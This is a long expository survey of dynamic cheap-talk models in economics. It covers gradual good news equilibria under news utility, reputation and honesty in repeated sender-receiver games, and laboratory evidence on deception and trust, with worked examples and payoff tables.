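If the expert does not discount, she loses nothing by waiting. Suppose she plans to stop at the first number above 0.9. She can then expect 0.95 from waiting, so she would rather wait when she sees 0.91, and her plan fails the one-step check. A threshold of 0.99 fails in the same way at 0.991. If she waits for exactly 1, she will almost certainly wait for ever and get 0. Every threshold below 1 is worse than a higher one that is still below 1, so she has no best response to an investor who follows her advice.

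## A full construction: good news released in steps

In the running example, the sender raises the receiver's belief once and then babbles. With more periods to speak in, she may be able to raise it several times, which would suit a receiver who likes good news in instalments. Duraj and He call the result a gradual good news equilibrium. In state G, the receiver's belief climbs through a fixed sequence of values until he learns the truth. In state B, it climbs through the same values until, at some point, it drops to 0. (Babbling counts as the case with no climb at all.)

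Once the analyst has picked one belief in the sequence, the incentives of a sender in state B restrict the next one, often to a single value.

### The condition on each step

Suppose the belief is about to rise from q to q′, where q′ < 1. As in the running example, the sender in state B must sometimes send the hopeful message and sometimes reveal the state, so both must give her the same payoff.

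Revealing the state gives her μ(−q) and nothing afterwards, because the belief then stays at 0. The hopeful message gives her μ(q′ − q) now, plus whatever she can expect later. If q′ is the last value in the sequence, the belief stays there until the receiver learns the truth, and the rest of her payoff is μ(−q′). If another step follows, the belief stays at q′ until the period of that step, when she again uses both messages and is again indifferent. We can then value her position as if she were certain to reveal the state in that period, which also gives μ(−q′). In both cases,

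μ(q′ − q) + μ(−q′) = μ(−q).

A rise in belief followed by a collapse must be worth exactly as much as telling the truth immediately. This proves half of Duraj and He's characterisation (Proposition 12 in the working paper and Proposition 4 in the published version), namely that the beliefs in every gradual good news equilibrium satisfy the condition at each step. The other half is that any rising sequence of beliefs that satisfies the condition belongs to some equilibrium, provided the sender has enough periods.

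To prove that half, we need to know what false hope is worth when it lasts for several periods. Suppose that in state B the belief climbs from q(0) to q(3) in three steps and then collapses. The receiver's news utility is

μ(q(1) − q(0)) + μ(q(2) − q(1)) + μ(q(3) − q(2)) + μ(−q(3)).

By the condition, the last two terms add up to μ(−q(2)). Adding the term before them gives μ(−q(1)), and adding the one before that gives μ(−q(0)), the payoff from telling the receiver the truth at the start. The same cancellation works for any number of steps. A receiver whom the sender keeps hopeful for years therefore ends up with the same total as one who hears the bad news at once, on every possible path and not only on average.

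### From the beliefs to an equilibrium

The construction uses a prior q(0) and rising beliefs q(1), …, q(J), all below 1, that satisfy the condition. The sender needs at least J periods in which to speak.

In each of the first J periods, a sender who has not yet sent b says g in state G. In state B she says g with the probability that makes hearing g move the belief from q(t − 1) to q(t), and otherwise says b. After sending b, or after period J, she babbles, choosing her message by a coin toss.

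The belief map assigns q(t) to a history of t messages, all g, for t up to J. It assigns 0 to any history with a b among its first J messages. From period J on, the belief does not change, so a b sent in a later period is babble and does not lower it.

The coin toss puts every history on-path, so Bayes' rule determines the entire belief map. In Duraj and He's version, the sender always says b when she babbles. A later g is then off-path, and Duraj and He assign it the same belief as b.

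By the one-shot deviation principle, we only have to compare g and b at each state-history pair. Where the sender babbles, her message doesn't affect any later belief, so she is indifferent between g and b.

In state B, before the first b, she gets μ(−q) if she reveals the state at the current belief q. If she says g instead and then returns to her strategy, the belief rises for some number of steps and then falls to zero, either because she sends b or because the receiver learns the truth in period T. By the cancellation above, the total is μ(−q) no matter when the belief falls, so she is indifferent and willing to mix.

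In state G, following the strategy takes the belief from q to 1 in one or more further steps. Diminishing sensitivity makes several gains worth more than a single gain of the same total size, so this is worth at least μ(1 − q). If she says b instead, the belief falls to 0 and returns to 1 at the end, which gives μ(−q) + μ(1). Splitting a gain of 1 into two parts shows that

μ(1) < μ(1 − q) + μ(q) ≤ μ(1 − q) − μ(−q),

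where the second inequality is loss aversion. Rearranging, μ(−q) + μ(1) is less than μ(1 − q), so she strictly prefers g. That covers every kind of pair and completes the proof.

The argument also shows that the receiver prefers any such equilibrium with at least one step over babbling. His payoff in B is the same in both, and in G he gets his good news in several parts.

### Five steps from a prior of 1/3

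Duraj and He illustrate the result with a quadratic function. A gain of x is worth 2x − x², and a loss, where x is negative, is worth 2.1x + 0.2x². A small loss hurts slightly more than a gain of the same size pleases, and sensitivity diminishes much faster for gains than for losses.

Write r for the size of the step, q′ − q. The condition becomes

2r − r² − 2.1q′ + 0.2q′² = −2.1q + 0.2q².

Since q′² − q² = r(2q + r), we can move everything to one side and divide by r, which leaves −0.1 − r + 0.4q + 0.2r = 0. The step is therefore r = 0.5q − 0.125, and

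q′ = 1.5q − 0.125.

(A line in the printed derivation omits the square on r in one term, but the final formula is correct.)

From a prior of 1/3, the rule gives five beliefs, rising from 0.375 to 0.883. These are the beliefs whose message probabilities appeared in an earlier table. The next value would be about 1.2, which is not a probability, so the sequence ends after five steps.

Let T = 7, so that the sender speaks six times and babbles in the sixth period. She speaks after 63 possible histories, which gives 126 state-history pairs. At 57 of these histories she has already sent b, and at one more she has sent g five times and has nothing left to convey. Her message matters only at the remaining five histories, which give ten pairs.

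| Belief before | Belief after g | In G, from g | In G, from b | In B, from g | In B, from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.375 | 1.241 | 0.322 | −0.678 | −0.678 |
| 0.375 | 0.438 | 1.159 | 0.241 | −0.759 | −0.759 |
| 0.438 | 0.531 | 1.038 | 0.120 | −0.880 | −0.880 |
| 0.531 | 0.672 | 0.859 | −0.059 | −1.059 | −1.059 |
| 0.672 | 0.883 | 0.598 | −0.321 | −1.321 | −1.321 |

The first row gives the payoffs for the whole game. In G the receiver gets 1.241, compared with 0.889 if the sender babbles throughout. In B he gets −0.678 either way. The most misled receiver in B collects gains worth 1.020 over five periods and then takes a single loss worth 1.698, for the same total of −0.678.

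The sender can stop after any step and babble from then on, but she can't skip a step. With a single step to 0.375, the payoff in G is 0.941. A second step raises it to 1.011, a third to 1.099 and a fourth to 1.191. More time therefore helps the receiver up to T = 6, when all five steps fit, but adds nothing in this family of equilibria after that.

The number of steps also depends on the prior. Under the rule, each step multiplies the belief's distance above 0.25 by 1.5. A prior of 1/2 allows two steps, to 0.625 and 0.8125, and a prior of 0.26 allows ten. A prior of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, allows none.

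The evidence on whether real receivers like this kind of news is mixed. Duraj and He cite an experiment by Faruk Gul and colleagues in which, when good news came in steps and bad news all at once, 59 percent of subjects preferred gradual information to learning everything early. Only 40 percent did when the pattern was reversed. Two other experiments on the same kind of preference reached opposite conclusions.

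### Why the steps grow, and why they run out

The steps in the example grow by half each time, from 0.042 to 0.211, because the receiver has diminishing sensitivity to losses. A rise of 0.042 from 1/3 gives him 0.0816 now and adds 0.0816 to his later disappointment. From 0.375, a rise of the same size still gives him 0.0816 but adds only 0.0809 to his later disappointment, because that disappointment is already larger. The sender in B would therefore always give this much false hope, and the message would stop being believable. A larger step makes the gain and the added disappointment equal again.

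Duraj and He prove that the steps grow for other functions with diminishing sensitivity, under two further conditions. At most one step size from any belief may leave the sender indifferent, and a sufficiently small false hope must be better than the truth. These conditions imply that every step smaller than the one that leaves the sender indifferent is better than the truth in state B.

If the belief rises by d from q and then by s, then s must be larger than d. Suppose instead that s is no larger than d. From q, a rise of s would have been at least as good as the truth. From q + d, the same rise brings the same pleasure and less extra pain, so it is strictly better than the truth. This contradicts the condition that the sender is indifferent at the second step.

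The theorem requires the second condition to hold at every belief, but in the quadratic example it fails at beliefs below 0.25, where even the smallest false hope is worse than the truth. Duraj and He prove the quadratic case separately, from the formula for q′. Square-root news utility with the same exponent for gains and losses satisfies both conditions.

Growing steps must run out because the belief can't exceed 1. The sender's incentives show what happens at the end. At 0.883, revealing state B gives her −1.698. If she could make the receiver certain of G and let him find out later that he was wrong, she would get −1.679. Smaller exaggerations also beat the truth at this belief, so no hopeful message is believable any more, and she has to babble. (The receiver's last gain in state G, from 0.883 to 1, is only 0.117. It can be smaller than the step before because it comes from the truth,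 which the sender can't fake.)

The limit of five steps also holds when the horizon is random, whatever the probability δ that the game continues. In B, the sender's total is −0.678 no matter when the truth comes out, so δ has no effect on her indifference or on the sequence of beliefs. In G, the receiver loses some of his instalments if the truth leaks early. His expected payoff there is about 1.175 at δ = 0.9 and 1.013 at δ = 0.5.

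With other quadratic functions, there can be even fewer steps. Duraj and He show that there can be at most one if sensitivity diminishes faster for losses than for gains. For example, let a gain of x be worth 2x − 0.2x² and a change of x below zero be worth 2.8x + 0.8x². From a prior of 1/3, small false hopes are now worse than the truth and large ones are better. A false hope that raises the belief to 0.778 is exactly as good as the truth. From 0.778, every false hope is better than the truth, so the sender can't raise the belief again.

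### What a committed sender would do differently

A sender who could commit to her message probabilities would not need to be indifferent in state B. The comparison is simplest with T = 2, when she speaks once. Duraj and He show that with quadratic utility of this kind, the best rule either reveals state B or raises the belief to some value p.

With a prior of 1/3, Bayes' rule requires the belief to reach p with probability 1/(3p). After substituting the quadratic function and averaging over the two states, the part of her expected payoff that depends on p is one third of

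1.3p − 1.2p² − 0.1/p.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2.4p³ − 1.3p² − 0.1 = 0, and the solution is about 0.643. The equilibrium step goes only to 0.375.

| One message, prior 1/3 | Payoff in G | Payoff in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.889 | −0.678 | −0.156 |
| Equilibrium, belief rises to 0.375 | 0.941 | −0.678 | −0.138 |
| Commitment, belief rises to 0.643 | 1.110 | −0.696 | −0.094 |

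To produce a belief of 0.643, the sender has to give false hope in B about 28 percent of the time. Each time, she gets −0.744 instead of the −0.678 she would get by telling the truth. The commitment is worthwhile because the larger step splits the good news in G more evenly, which gains her more than she loses in B.

Without commitment, a sender in state B has no reason to accept −0.744 for the sake of a receiver in state G. She tells the truth every time, so the hopeful message takes the belief to 1 instead of 0.643. The committed path for λ = 1.5, discussed earlier, failed because the sender in B liked the false hope too much. Without commitment, a benevolent sender can therefore be either too honest or too dishonest to carry out the best plan.

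Duraj and He point out that the problem disappears if sensitivity does not diminish, so that news utility is a straight line for gains and a steeper straight line for losses. Even a sender who can commit then does no better than letting the receiver learn everything at once, which is what happens under babbling.

### When false hope always pays

Loss aversion is what allows the condition to hold at all. If μ is symmetric, so that μ(−x) = −μ(x), diminishing sensitivity gives μ(x) < μ(x − q) + μ(q) for any x above q. Changing the signs of μ(x) and μ(q) turns this into

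μ(−q) < μ(x − q) + μ(−x).

Any false hope is then strictly better than the truth, and no belief satisfies the indifference condition.

This rules out gradual good news, and Duraj and He prove that no other equilibrium improves on babbling. If the messages in the last speaking period move the belief from q, some message raises it and another lowers it. In state G, the sender never lowers it, because a fall followed by a larger rise is worth less than μ(1 − q), while raising it in steps is worth at least that much. Only a sender in B would use the lowering message, so that message must reveal the state and take the belief to 0. But she would rather send the message that raises the belief, which is a contradiction. The sender must therefore babble in the last speaking period.

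We can then treat the previous period as the last one and repeat the argument back to the first period. The only equilibrium payoff is therefore the babbling payoff, for any horizon and any number of messages.

The published proof is longer. It lists five possible combinations of beliefs in the last speaking period and excludes two, which it labels (iii) and (iv). But the combinations in which the sender mixes the truth with an inconclusive false hope are (iii) and (v). This error doesn't affect the result, because the inequality excludes everything except babbling.

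With some loss aversion, the question becomes how much is enough. For the square-root function, the condition for a step from q to x is

√(x − q) = λ(√x − √q).

Since x − q = (√x − √q)(√x + √q), we can square both sides and divide by √x − √q to get √x + √q = λ²(√x − √q). Solving for x gives

x = q · [(λ² + 1)/(λ² − 1)]².

For λ = 3 and q = 1/2, this is 1/2 × (10/8)² = 25/32, the belief in the running example. Each step multiplies the belief by the same factor, which is 25/16 when λ = 3. A second step from 25/32 would exceed 1, but from a prior of 0.1 the sender could take five steps. With stronger loss aversion the factor is closer to 1, so the sender can take more steps.

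A step is possible only if x is below 1. This requires

λ² > (1 + √q)/(1 − √q),

and for q = 1/2 the right-hand side is (√2 + 1)/(√2 − 1) = (√2 + 1)². The threshold is therefore λ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41, as stated at the start. At this value, the sender in B is indifferent between telling the truth and making the receiver certain of G. Below it, every false hope pays, however extreme. The working paper also has a general test for when babbling is the only outcome, but in this case it covers only values of λ below √2. The threshold rises with the prior. It is about 1.39 when q = 0.1 and 6.16 when q = 0.9.

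Because of the threshold, a receiver can be better off with more loss aversion. With T = 2 and a prior of 1/2, a receiver with λ = 2.4 can get only the babbling payoff, about −0.495. A receiver with λ = 2.5 feels every loss more strongly, but the sender can credibly raise his belief to 0.954 before he learns the truth. His good news in state G then comes in two parts, and his expected payoff rises to −0.439. By λ = 3 it has fallen to −0.562, because the pain in state B outweighs this benefit. If the sender could commit, more loss aversion would never make the receiver better off, since it would not raise the value of any given path.

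### Why two messages are enough

All these constructions use only two messages, g and b. To prove that this restriction is without loss of generality, Duraj and He start from an equilibrium with more messages and build a new one with two, period by period.

The proof pairs each new history with an old one at which the receiver holds the same belief. The history before any message pairs with itself. Suppose the belief at a pair of histories is strictly between 0 and 1. If the old strategy can move it next to another value strictly between 0 and 1, that value must occur in both states, because a message that the sender uses in only one state reveals that state. The new sender's behavior depends on whether the old sender sometimes reveals the state.

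| Old equilibrium at this point | New sender in G | New sender in B |
|---|---|---|
| Can reveal G and can reveal B | g | b |
| Can reveal G only | Mixes, so that b lowers the belief to the lowest value in the old equilibrium | b |
| Can reveal B only | g | Mixes, so that g raises the belief to the highest value in the old equilibrium |
| Can reveal neither | Mixes between the nearest old beliefs on either side | Mixes between the same two beliefs |

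In the last row, if the old belief can stay unchanged, the new sender can babble. Once the belief reaches 0 or 1, she tosses a coin in every remaining period.

Each new message leads to the same belief as some old message. We extend the list by pairing the new history that ends in the new message with the old history that ends in that old message.

In the first case, the working paper mistakenly has the sender say g with probability 1 in both states. She must say b in state B. Otherwise the message would not change the belief, and the old equilibrium might contain no message that leaves the belief unchanged, so the list could not continue.

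The sender's expected payoff in each state is the same as in the old equilibrium. There, every message sequence she used in a given state had to give her the same payoff, and in the new equilibrium she reaches only beliefs that she already reached with positive probability in that state. How often each belief occurs may change.

The list also rules out profitable deviations. If the new sender gained by switching from g to b after some history, the old sender would have gained by switching to the corresponding message at the paired history. Once the belief reaches 0 or 1, no message changes it, so the new sender cannot gain by deviating then either.

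An example with the quadratic function and a prior of 1/3 shows what the reduction removes. The sender speaks twice and has three messages, "up", "wait" and "bad". In the first period, she says "up" or "wait" with equal probability in state G. In state B, she says "wait" with probability 1/2, "up" with probability 5/12 and "bad" with probability 1/12. By Bayes' rule, "up" raises the belief to 0.375, "wait" leaves it at 1/3 and "bad" lowers it to 0. After "up" or "bad" she babbles, and after "wait" she takes the step to 0.375 in the second period. This is an equilibrium. She gets 0.941 in G and −0.678 in B, whether the step comes in the first period or the second.

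The old sender can reveal B but not G in the first period, so the third row of the table applies. The highest belief she can produce is 0.375. In the new equilibrium, she therefore says g in state G, says g with probability 5/6 in state B, and babbles in the second period. She never waits, but the payoffs are still 0.941 and −0.678.

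## New facts each period: honesty, reputation and punishment

In Duraj and He's game, the sender has one fact to report, and the receiver can check her messages only when the game ends. A seller or a financial adviser, by contrast, reports on something new each time, and the receiver often finds out soon whether the last report was true. He learns nothing about a new, unrelated fact from an old message, but he may learn whether to trust the sender.

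### Honesty under threat

Suppose a seller offers a buyer a new item each period. The item is good (G) or bad (B) with equal probability, independently of earlier items. The seller sees which it is, says "good" or "bad", and earns 1 if the buyer buys it. The buyer gains 1 from a good item and loses 2 from a bad one, so he won't buy without information. After he decides, both learn the item's quality, even if he didn't buy it.

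If these two met only once, the seller would call every item good and the buyer would ignore her. In a repeated game, she can tell the truth, and he can believe her, until her first false report. From then on she babbles and he never buys.

While trust lasts, the seller makes a sale half the time, so trust is worth 0.5 a period. Passing off a bad item as good earns her 1 now and ends trust for good. With a discount factor of δ, honesty is worthwhile if

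0.5(δ + δ² + …) = 0.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means that δ must be at least 2/3.

A history in this game lists every message, item and purchase so far, but the strategies depend only on whether the seller has ever made a false report. If she hasn't, the buyer assigns probability 1 to G after "good" and 0 after "bad". If she has, the buyer assigns probability 1/2 to G after either message. The seller's strategy therefore needs only four checks, however long the game has lasted. With δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 4.5 today.

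| Trust | Item | Payoff from "good" | Payoff from "bad" | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | good | 5.5 | 0 | "good" |
| Intact | bad | 1 | 4.5 | "bad" |
| Lost | good | 0 | 0 | coin toss |
| Lost | bad | 0 | 0 | coin toss |

The buyer's purchases don't affect later play, so he only has to make the best choice in each period. The game is continuous at infinity, so these checks are enough.

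This equilibrium fails if the players know which period is the last, even if the game lasts a thousand periods and nobody discounts. In the last period the seller has no future sales to protect, so she would send whichever message was more likely to sell the item. The buyer therefore learns nothing useful and doesn't buy. In the period before, a lie can't reduce her later sales, which will be zero anyway, so the buyer doesn't buy then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. It relies on the last period having only one equilibrium payoff for the seller. If the last period also had an equilibrium with sales, the players could reserve it for a seller with a clean record.

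### When babbling is a poor punishment

The threat works because the seller does badly under babbling. If the buyer lost only 0.5 on a bad item, he would buy every item even without information, and the seller would prefer babbling to trust.

Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, prove a general result of this kind. The state and the receiver's action are numbers between 0 and 1, and the receiver wants them to match. The sender always wants a higher action, but each further increase is worth no more to her than the last. If an uninformed receiver chooses an action at least as high as the average state, the sender likes that constant action at least as much as actions that match the state each period. She therefore gains by exaggerating now and loses nothing if babbling follows, so the threat of babbling can't keep her fully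 honest at any discount factor.

Another difficulty arises when babbling hurts both players. The buyer earns 0.5 a period while he trusts the seller and nothing once he stops. After a lie, both would gain by agreeing to forget it, but a seller who expects forgiveness has no reason to be honest. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, therefore consider only equilibria in which the players never reach a point where both would prefer another point of the same equilibrium. They prove, under fairly weak conditions, that the receiver's payoff in such an equilibrium can't come close to the best he could get without this requirement.

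The buyer has to share the benefits of honesty with the seller. Suppose he uses a public lottery to buy 30 percent of the items that she admits are bad. She then earns 0.65 a period and he earns 0.2. After a lie, he spends some periods buying no admitted bad items and only half of those she calls good, while she stays honest. This gives him 0.25 a period, which is more than 0.2, so he doesn't want to forgive her early. She gets 0.25, and could get at most 0.5 by lying. If he refuses an item selected by the lottery, she spends some periods calling everything good, and he has to buy it.

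With patient players, this arrangement works only if he buys more than 20 percent of the items admitted to be bad. His payoff is therefore below 0.3, compared with 0.5 under full trust.

### A friend or an enemy

So far the receiver has known what the sender wants. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives. A sender builds a reputation by providing accurate information, and Sobel describes when the sender gains from exploiting that reputation to mislead the receiver.

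In a two-period version, the state in each period is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender makes a report about it, and the receiver picks a number between 0 and 1 and then learns the state. The receiver loses the squared distance between his number and the state. The sender is either a friend, who has the same payoff as the receiver, or an enemy, who gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver initially believes the sender is a friend with probability 0.6, and neither player discounts future payoffs.

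In the second period, let r be the receiver's belief that the sender is a friend. A friend tells the truth. If r is at least 1/2, an enemy lies. The receiver thinks the report is true with probability r, so he picks a number 1 − r away from it. When an enemy has lied, that number is r away from the truth, and she gets r². If r is below 1/2 and an enemy always lied, the receiver would pick a number closer to the opposite of her report, and she would do better by telling the truth. She therefore mixes so that the report is true half the time across both types of sender. He picks 1/2, and she gets 1/4. An exposed enemy, with r = 0, also gets 1/4.

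In the first period, the enemy lies with some probability, and the receiver expects a lie with probability d, which is 0.4 times that probability. He picks a number d away from the report. A false report exposes the enemy, and a true one raises the belief in a friend to 0.6/(1 − d). Over both periods, the enemy gets

(1 − d)² + 1/4 from lying first,

d² + [0.6/(1 − d)]² from telling the truth first.

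If the enemy always lied in the first period, a true report would prove that the sender was a friend, so the enemy would gain by telling the truth. If she always told the truth in that period, the receiver would believe her completely, and she would gain by lying. Her payoffs from lying and telling the truth are equal when d is about 0.279. She then tells the truth with probability 0.30, and a true report raises the receiver's belief that the sender is a friend from 0.6 to 0.83.

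There are six checks, two for each possible record. Because the states 0 and 1 are symmetric, we can compare telling the truth with lying.

| First report | Sender | Payoff from truth | Payoff from lie | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not yet made | friend | −0.106 | −0.770 | truth |
| not yet made | enemy | 0.770 | 0.770 | truth with probability 0.30 |
| true | friend | −0.028 | −0.692 | truth |
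| true | enemy | 0.028 | 0.692 | lie |
| false | friend | −0.25 | −0.25 | truth |
| false | enemy | 0.25 | 0.25 | coin toss |

The friend's row after a false report describes an unreachable pair, since only an enemy lies.

The enemy's behaviour changes with the prior. Suppose the prior is r and she always lies in the first period. Lying then gives her r² + 1/4, while a true report would give her (1 − r)² + 1. Lying is at least as good when 2r − 1 ≥ 3/4, so she lies at once if the prior is 7/8 or higher. The receiver already trusts her so much that she gains nothing by waiting. If the prior is 1/4 or lower, she lies so often that the first report is true only half the time. The receiver then learns nothing about the state from the report, but his belief that she is a friend doubles if it turns out to be true.

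The enemy's choice also depends on the stakes. Suppose the second period counts twice as much as the first, and the receiver treats any lie as proof of an enemy. An enemy who tells the truth first and lies later then gets 2r², while one who lies first gets at most 1.5. She therefore always tells the truth first if the prior r is about 0.87 or higher. With equal stakes, she would lie in the first period even at a slightly higher prior.

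Morris (2001) writes in *Political Correctness* that Sobel assumed the friendly sender tells the truth, as did Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992), who added noise to the sender's information. In both models, an enemy sometimes tells the truth to build her reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. The enemy behaves the same way in the two-period example, but there the friend's honesty passes the checks and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

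### When a friend has reason to lie

Morris shows that the friend may not report honestly when she is sometimes mistaken and the other kind of sender is biased in one direction. In his model, an adviser sees a signal that matches the state with probability γ. The friend is a good adviser, who wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad adviser always wants a higher action.

In the informative equilibrium of the last period, a good adviser reports her signal and a bad one always says 1. If λ is the belief that she is good, the decision maker's action after hearing 1 is

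(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ).

With γ = 0.9, this is 0.63 when λ is 0.5 and 0.77 when λ is 0.8. A good adviser's reports have more effect when the decision maker trusts her, so she cares about her reputation, though not for its own sake.

In any informative first-period equilibrium, the bad adviser says 1 more often than the good one. Saying 1 therefore lowers an adviser's reputation even if the state turns out to be 1. A good adviser who sees a 1 may say 0 to protect her influence on later decisions. If those decisions matter enough to her, no informative equilibrium exists in the first period. In Morris's example, a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is bad policy recommends it anyway, so that a policymaker won't mistake her for a racist and discount her later advice.

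In Morris's model, reputation concerns still make a bad adviser's first-period advice less biased, and the decision maker may learn which kind of adviser he has. Whether these gains outweigh the good adviser's lost honesty depends on the model's parameters.

### Can reputation replace commitment?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't carry out her best rule without commitment. Over a long career, each judge could look up how her earlier cases turned out, which might seem to make up for the lack of commitment.

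In *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023), a patient sender meets a new receiver each period, and each receiver sees all past states and recommendations. The state is good with probability p < 1/2. The sender earns 1 if the receiver takes the good action, and loses c < 1 whenever her recommendation doesn't match the state. The receiver takes the good action if he thinks the probability that the state is good is at least 1/2.

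A sender who could commit would recommend the good action always in the good state and with probability p/(1 − p) in the bad state. This would give her p + p(1 − c), which is 0.54 when p = 0.3 and c = 0.2. But if receivers know c, she can never get more than p, or 0.3, no matter how patient she is. To persuade anyone, she must sometimes admit that the state is bad. The indifference condition implies that admitting it every time would give her the same payoff over the whole game, and she would then get the good action only in good states.

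If receivers don't know the sender's lying cost, she can imitate a sender with a higher cost, who is more trustworthy. The sender with the highest possible cost has nobody better to imitate and still can't get more than p, but all the others can. As the highest possible cost approaches 1, every sender's best equilibrium payoff approaches what she would get with commitment. Pei regards this as a proof of concept, because constructing such equilibria in more general games is intractable. The result also describes only the best equilibrium, and worse ones still exist.

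Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, obtain a guarantee that holds in every equilibrium, but their player announces what she will do instead of reporting a fact. In their example, a firm's costs are low or high with equal probability each period. When customers buy, the firm earns 1 from providing high quality if costs are low and loses 1 if they are high. A firm known for always providing high quality would average 0, while one known for keeping its word could average 0.5 by announcing high quality only when costs are low.

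Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period. They think the firm may be an honest type that keeps its word whenever it can. If a customer distrusts an announcement, he must think the firm is fairly likely to break its word, so keeping its word improves the firm's reputation with later customers. A patient firm therefore faces distrust in only a small share of periods.

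The guarantee also requires that each action is sometimes impossible, as when a contractor is ill, and that the firm usually knows in advance what it can do. If every action is always possible, Fudenberg and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the firm gets 0. The guarantee can fail too if customers see every past announcement and action, so a fuller record can leave the firm worse off. A reputation for truthfully announcing its costs would not be enough, because customers could still expect low quality whatever the firm said, and buy nothing.

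### Reports that nobody can check

In many relationships the receiver never learns the earlier states, so he can't catch an individual lie. He can still notice when an adviser recommends every investment. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, build equilibria from this kind of monitoring.

In their example, the state is L or R with equal probability each period, and the receiver chooses l or r. The sender gets 2 whenever he chooses r. If he chooses l, she gets 1 in state R and c in state L, where c is between 1 and 2 (here, 1.5). The receiver averages 1 if he always chooses r, 0.5 if he always chooses l, and 1.5 if he matches the state. Under babbling he always chooses r, which is the sender's best outcome, so she does not fear it.

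Limiting how often the sender gets r, the action she prefers, can make her honest. In odd periods she reports the state and the receiver follows the report. In even periods he ignores her and switches to the action he did not choose in the previous period. A false report of R therefore gets her r now but prevents her from getting it in the next period. In state L, the truth gives her 1.5 + 2δ over the two periods and a lie gives her 2 + 1.25δ, so she is honest if δ is at least 2/3. If the receiver deviates from this plan, both players babble forever after.

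When he has to choose l in an even period, he expects only 0.5 in that period. He could choose r instead, for 1, and then get 1 in every later period under babbling, so he follows the plan only if δ is at least √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Renault and colleagues argue that he never wants to depart because he expects at least 1 in every period. This slip doesn't affect their theorem, which concerns very patient players.

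Longer blocks of periods work better. The receiver follows the reports until the sender has announced one of the states N times in a block of 2N periods, and then repeats the action taken less often so far until the block ends. If N is large and the players are patient, the sender tells the truth most of the time, and the payoffs approach those of full honesty.

The theorem extends this to states that are correlated over time, as long as today's state eventually stops being informative about later ones. A pair of average payoffs is close to an equilibrium outcome for patient players if the receiver gets at least his babbling payoff and truthful reporting is the sender's best rule among those that use each message as often as the corresponding state occurs.

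*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain 2026) uses similar quotas when the sender never sees what the receiver does. Suppose the prosecutor handles a long series of cases and may announce "guilty" in 60 percent of them. She wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty, so she can't gain by changing which ones she names. She is then willing to name all the guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones, as the best commitment rule requires. Jain proves that a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state can always get her commitment payoff this way.

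This result requires a weaker kind of equilibrium than the one used so far. When a quota runs out, the receiver must ignore what he hears and may have to take an action that is bad for him. The sender can't see whether he does so and can't punish a refusal, so the receiver's strategy fails a one-step check at those histories. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which only requires that no player can gain more than a small amount over the whole game by deviating. In long blocks the quotas run out late enough that the receiver's loss is small. According to Jain, Aditya Kuvalekar, Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos showed in 2022 that under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, with independent states, repetition doesn't help such a sender at all.

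The prosecutor's indifference causes a problem when she relies on reputation instead of quotas. Judges who have seen only her past announcements know that she says "guilty" 60 percent of the time, but not whether she is choosing defendants at random. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, show that a reputation for the right frequency is enough if her commitment rule is strictly better for her than any other rule with the same frequency. This condition never holds in pure cheap talk with a sender like the prosecutor, but a small cost of lying can make it hold. If judges also think she may be someone who always follows the rule, then for a large class of rules a patient prosecutor can secure nearly her commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

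Records can also be misleading because some lies are never detected. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies an online seller whose public score rises when she admits that an item is bad and falls when a buyer detects a lie. Undetected lies leave it unchanged. If she lies about half of her bad items and buyers detect a fifth of the lies, her record contains five admissions for every detected lie. Her score then settles around 0.83, although her true honesty rate is 0.5.

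Buyers in the model take the score at face value, and Arcaklioglu and Eksin don't claim that this is equilibrium behaviour. If buyers instead know the detection rate and correct for it, the seller gains nothing by managing her score. Even with trusting buyers, building up a good score and then exploiting it is no better than holding it at one well-chosen level, if the score adjusts slowly. Unlike Sobel's enemy, who waits for the right moment to lie, this seller has no last period and no period that matters more than the others. In simulations with seasonal demand, the seller did gain from cycles of building up her score and exploiting it.

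### Senders and receivers in the laboratory

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) tested a game much like the two-period example. It had 20 periods and the same squared-error payoffs, but the fifth period counted five times as much as any other. The friends were computers that always told the truth, and they made up 20 percent of senders in the standard sessions. The human senders were enemies. The 23 sessions had 417 participants, mostly students in Paris.

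The game has a unique sequential equilibrium. The table gives its predictions as long as the sender has not yet lied. The belief column follows from the lie probabilities by Bayes' rule.

| Period | Belief that the sender is a computer | Probability that a human lies | Distance between report and receiver's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.458 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.387 | 0.204 |
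| 4 | 0.59 | 0.203 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.354 |

Trust grows with each true report, but the receiver should become wary again in the fifth period, when any human who has not yet lied will do so. Only about 14 percent of human senders should wait that long, and they should earn no more than those who lie earlier.

In fact, 28 percent of senders waited to lie. Over the first five periods they earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. Waiting worked because most receivers kept trusting the reports. After four true reports, the fifth was false about half the time, yet the average receiver stayed only about 0.29 away from the report, roughly as close as in the period before. Most receivers (57 percent) never became more cautious while the reports were true. The 24 percent who became cautious only in the fifth period earned 695 points, compared with 615 for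 the trusting majority.

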